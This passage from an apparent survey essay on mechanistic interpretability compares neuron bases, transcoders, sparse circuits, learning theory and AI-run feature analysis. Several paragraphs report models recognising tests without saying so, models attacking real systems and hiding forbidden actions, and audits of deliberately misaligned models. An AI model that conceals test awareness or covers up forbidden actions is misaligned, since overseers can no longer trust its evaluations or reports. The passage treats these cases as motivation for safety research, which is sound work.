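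Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by looking at what a unit adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One unit responds both to a question about a password-cracking program and to a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In each case it adds the word "John", because the program is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a unit added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They also found that they usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those units represent concepts related to the fact.

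Whether a model's own units are better than transcoders probably depends on the transcoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that graphs from one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than graphs with the same number of the model's units, while graphs from another family did not.

If these results hold up, they remove one obstacle to analysis. But a list of each part's function doesn't explain what the parts do together. Each of the rules that control Robby, the can-collecting robot, is clear on its own, but the rules are hard to understand together. Similarly, someone might know what every unit in a language model responds to and still not know why the model gave a certain piece of advice.

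### What researchers should aim for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers cannot rule out deception or a drive for power in systems they do not understand. He wanted something like a brain scan that could find most of a model's problems, and hoped to have it by 2027, before models became too powerful. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

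Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, defended ambitious mechanistic interpretability in December 2025, arguing that people who understand a fault can fix its cause instead of suppressing its symptoms. Gao also thought the field was making measurable progress, because researchers were finding circuits that were simpler and more faithful to the model.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had just moved the other way. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, announced the change with Lewis Smith and other colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI instead of trying to reverse engineer whole models. It would choose problems where interpretability researchers could contribute something that others could not, and would measure progress by experiments. Researchers can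 quickly find out whether a method detects a particular kind of bad behaviour, but it can be hard to tell whether a partial explanation of a model is a step towards explaining everything.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave the example of Anthropic's safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour less reassuring. The researchers used steering to suppress this recognition and checked whether the model behaved worse. They had to find the activations that represented being in a test, but not explain how the model recognised one.

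Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to fully understand how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Another is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may learn less by reading it. These reasons make the work urgent but do not imply that a complete account is impossible, although a team that expected one soon would have had less reason to change its plans.

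Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the ambitious project was a mistake from the start. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that complex systems such as weather, brains and organisations do not reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and that people study them successfully at higher levels. They doubt that anyone could compress a huge model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They cite a DeepMind study in which researchers spent months working out how one large model answered multiple-choice questions, but their explanation partly failed when the questions changed. They recommend starting with patterns of activity across the whole model, which researchers can read and control without tracing every connection.

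The experiments with the web browser partly support Hendrycks and Hiscott, because steering with one broad pattern worked far better than changing individual components. But the pattern was fragile, and higher-level explanations, like explanations in terms of parts, can fail because they leave things out. The Dallas and Texas example also shows that some behaviour has a short explanation in terms of steps inside the model. Nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour is like this, because the quarter of prompts that Lindsey and colleagues could explain was not a random sample of everything the model does.

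The two sides also have different standards. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue mainly against an account that a person can hold in mind. ARC wants a near-complete account but does not require people to be able to read it, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection has less force against ARC's plan. Google DeepMind's team needs only correct answers to particular what-if questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, distinguishes six approaches to interpretability with different goals, and says it is unclear whether present methods are good enough to deal with the most serious failures that ordinary testing misses. That uncertainty is a problem for both the pragmatic and the ambitious approaches.

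### A physics of learning

Researchers might also look for laws that apply to neural networks in general. Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics and hope it will be to mechanistic interpretability what physics is to biology.

Some researchers are optimistic about explaining training because none of it is hidden. They know the network's layout, the data, the goal and the rule that updates the weights, and they can record every weight at every step. Physicists usually have to infer equations of motion from observations, but people wrote the equations that govern training. Training is still hard to explain because so many quantities interact.

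Simon and colleagues see several kinds of progress. Mathematicians can completely solve some simplified cases, such as networks whose units only add up their inputs. Other networks become easier to describe as their layers become infinitely wide, much as a gas is easier to describe when it has a vast number of molecules. Researchers have also found simple laws relating a model's error to its size and the amount of training data. They increasingly understand how to choose settings such as the size of each training step, and have found that different networks often develop similar internal representations.

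The theory would mainly predict averages and other summary statistics. For a particular model, it might predict how much the error would fall with twice as much data, whether training would become unstable, or what kinds of representation the model was likely to develop. It might also explain why networks form features at all, which would help interpretability researchers know what to look for.

It would not explain why that model answers "Austin", or find the activations that stand for Texas. Predictions of averages would also be unlikely to reveal a rare fault like the one in Hilton's example of the year 2032. Simon and colleagues say that the theory should not aim to describe everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be useless. They also expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks. A successful theory of deep learning might therefore explain little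 about ARC's 432-weight network, even if it correctly predicted how much better the next large language model would be.

The laws of learning would resemble the theory of evolution, which explains why animals have adaptations but not how a particular fly's brain works. They would be more precise than most laws in biology, and researchers could test them by training new networks. But to understand how a particular model works, researchers would still have to examine that model.

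### Training models that are easier to analyse

AI researchers can also change what they are trying to explain, whereas neuroscientists have to study the brains that evolution produced. A developer can train a new model with fewer connections, just as Clune and colleagues' simulations favoured networks with fewer of them.

In work on sparse circuits published in November 2025, OpenAI's researchers trained small transformers on computer code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit could therefore interact with only a few others, and the models had to learn the task using those few connections.

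A person can follow every step of the circuit that a sparse model uses to close quotation marks. One unit in the first layer detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. Much later in the network, attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model has to choose the closing mark. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar error on the training text.

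More complicated behaviour was harder to explain. A sparse model used a larger circuit to track the type of a variable in a program. The researchers could only partly describe this circuit, but their description still predicted some of the model's behaviour.

The researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones to become equally capable. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas leading language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. For a given size, making a model sparser made it easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, so a more capable model could have equally simple circuits, but it required more computation.

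Training a model this way gives less capability for the money than ordinary training, so the researchers also experimented with "bridges", which translate between the activations of an ordinary model and those of a sparse one that they train alongside it. Changing an understandable unit in the sparse model produces a corresponding change in the ordinary one through the bridge. The results were preliminary. Like an explanation based on a transcoder, one obtained through a bridge also describes a substitute that may not work the way the original does.

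Even so, the experiment shows that at least some of the difficulty of analysing trained networks comes from the way people train them rather than from the tasks, since models with a similar error had circuits of very different sizes. Nobody has shown whether the same is true of the abilities that make large models useful. A model might need a very large circuit to write a good legal argument, even if each unit had few connections.

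### Having AI systems do the analysis

A language model has too many parts for people to study one at a time. Spending ten seconds on each of the 30 million features that Lindsey and colleagues used would take one person nine and a half years of nonstop work. AI systems can work through them much faster, and several groups now use them to run experiments as well as to label features.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire had AI agents study units in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with about 35 billion weights. They first showed that most of the model's activity matters little, since silencing the weakest 92 per cent of activations each time it ran increased its error by only 2.9 per cent. The agents then examined what activated particular units and how those units affected the rest of the network, and described each one in ordinary English.

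In one of several checks, the researchers gave a description to another language model and asked whether the unit would be active in a given passage. The model was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random passages. This is a fairly easy test, because most random text has nothing to do with what a unit detects. A description as broad as "place names" could do well for a unit that responds only to Colorado.

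In a harder test, the second model used the description to predict how active the unit would be at each word, and the researchers replaced the real activations with these predictions. A worthless description would damage the language model's performance as much as removing the unit. The predictions repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired this way, although the test covered only strong activations. The researchers also used the descriptions to write new passages that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description captures what a unit responds to, since a description that only summarised old examples would give little help in writing better ones.

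It is less clear how much of the whole model these results explain. Errors in one layer would affect the next, so an average of 73 per cent for individual units does not mean that replacing them all with descriptions would keep 73 per cent of the model's ability. Large losses can also look minor on the usual scales. For example, Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a single sparse autoencoder, an older tool for extracting features, made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

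Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, have AI systems describe a model's whole state at one moment rather than its individual units. They train two copies of the model they are studying. One learns to turn a set of activations into a paragraph of text, and the other learns to recover the activations from that paragraph. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activations are close to the originals, so the text has to contain information about the original activations.

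Anthropic used this method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. The paragraphs revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. They also gave the method to AI agents assigned to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the data that had made the model misaligned.

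The paragraphs are easy to read but not necessarily true. Training directly rewards only how well the second copy can recover the activations, not accuracy or clarity. A false sentence could survive if it did not hinder that recovery, and the two copies could in principle come to use some words with meanings specific to them. A paragraph also describes what a model represents at one moment, not how its weights produced that state or how they will use it. Anthropic's researchers use simpler tools for the same purpose. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "Jacobian lens", which reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers and now more reliably finds the unstated steps in its reasoning.

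The usefulness of an AI-written explanation depends on the alternatives. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple search program choose units that might detect harmful text, partly using such explanations. The chosen units generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than a classifier that researchers had trained on labelled examples. The units needed no such examples, however, and they helped an investigator find hidden behaviour in models that other researchers had altered.

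None of these tests required a person to predict a model's behaviour from the explanations alone. The judges were mostly language models, which can read thousands of descriptions but may overlook the same things as the models that wrote them. Experiments on the model being explained are a better safeguard, because the effect of removing a unit does not depend on whether the judge finds its description convincing. People can check a sample of these experiments themselves and ask the AI system about the rest. Like the person-computer pair that Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen describe, they might then answer many what-if questions correctly but rely on the machine to identify which questions they should have asked.
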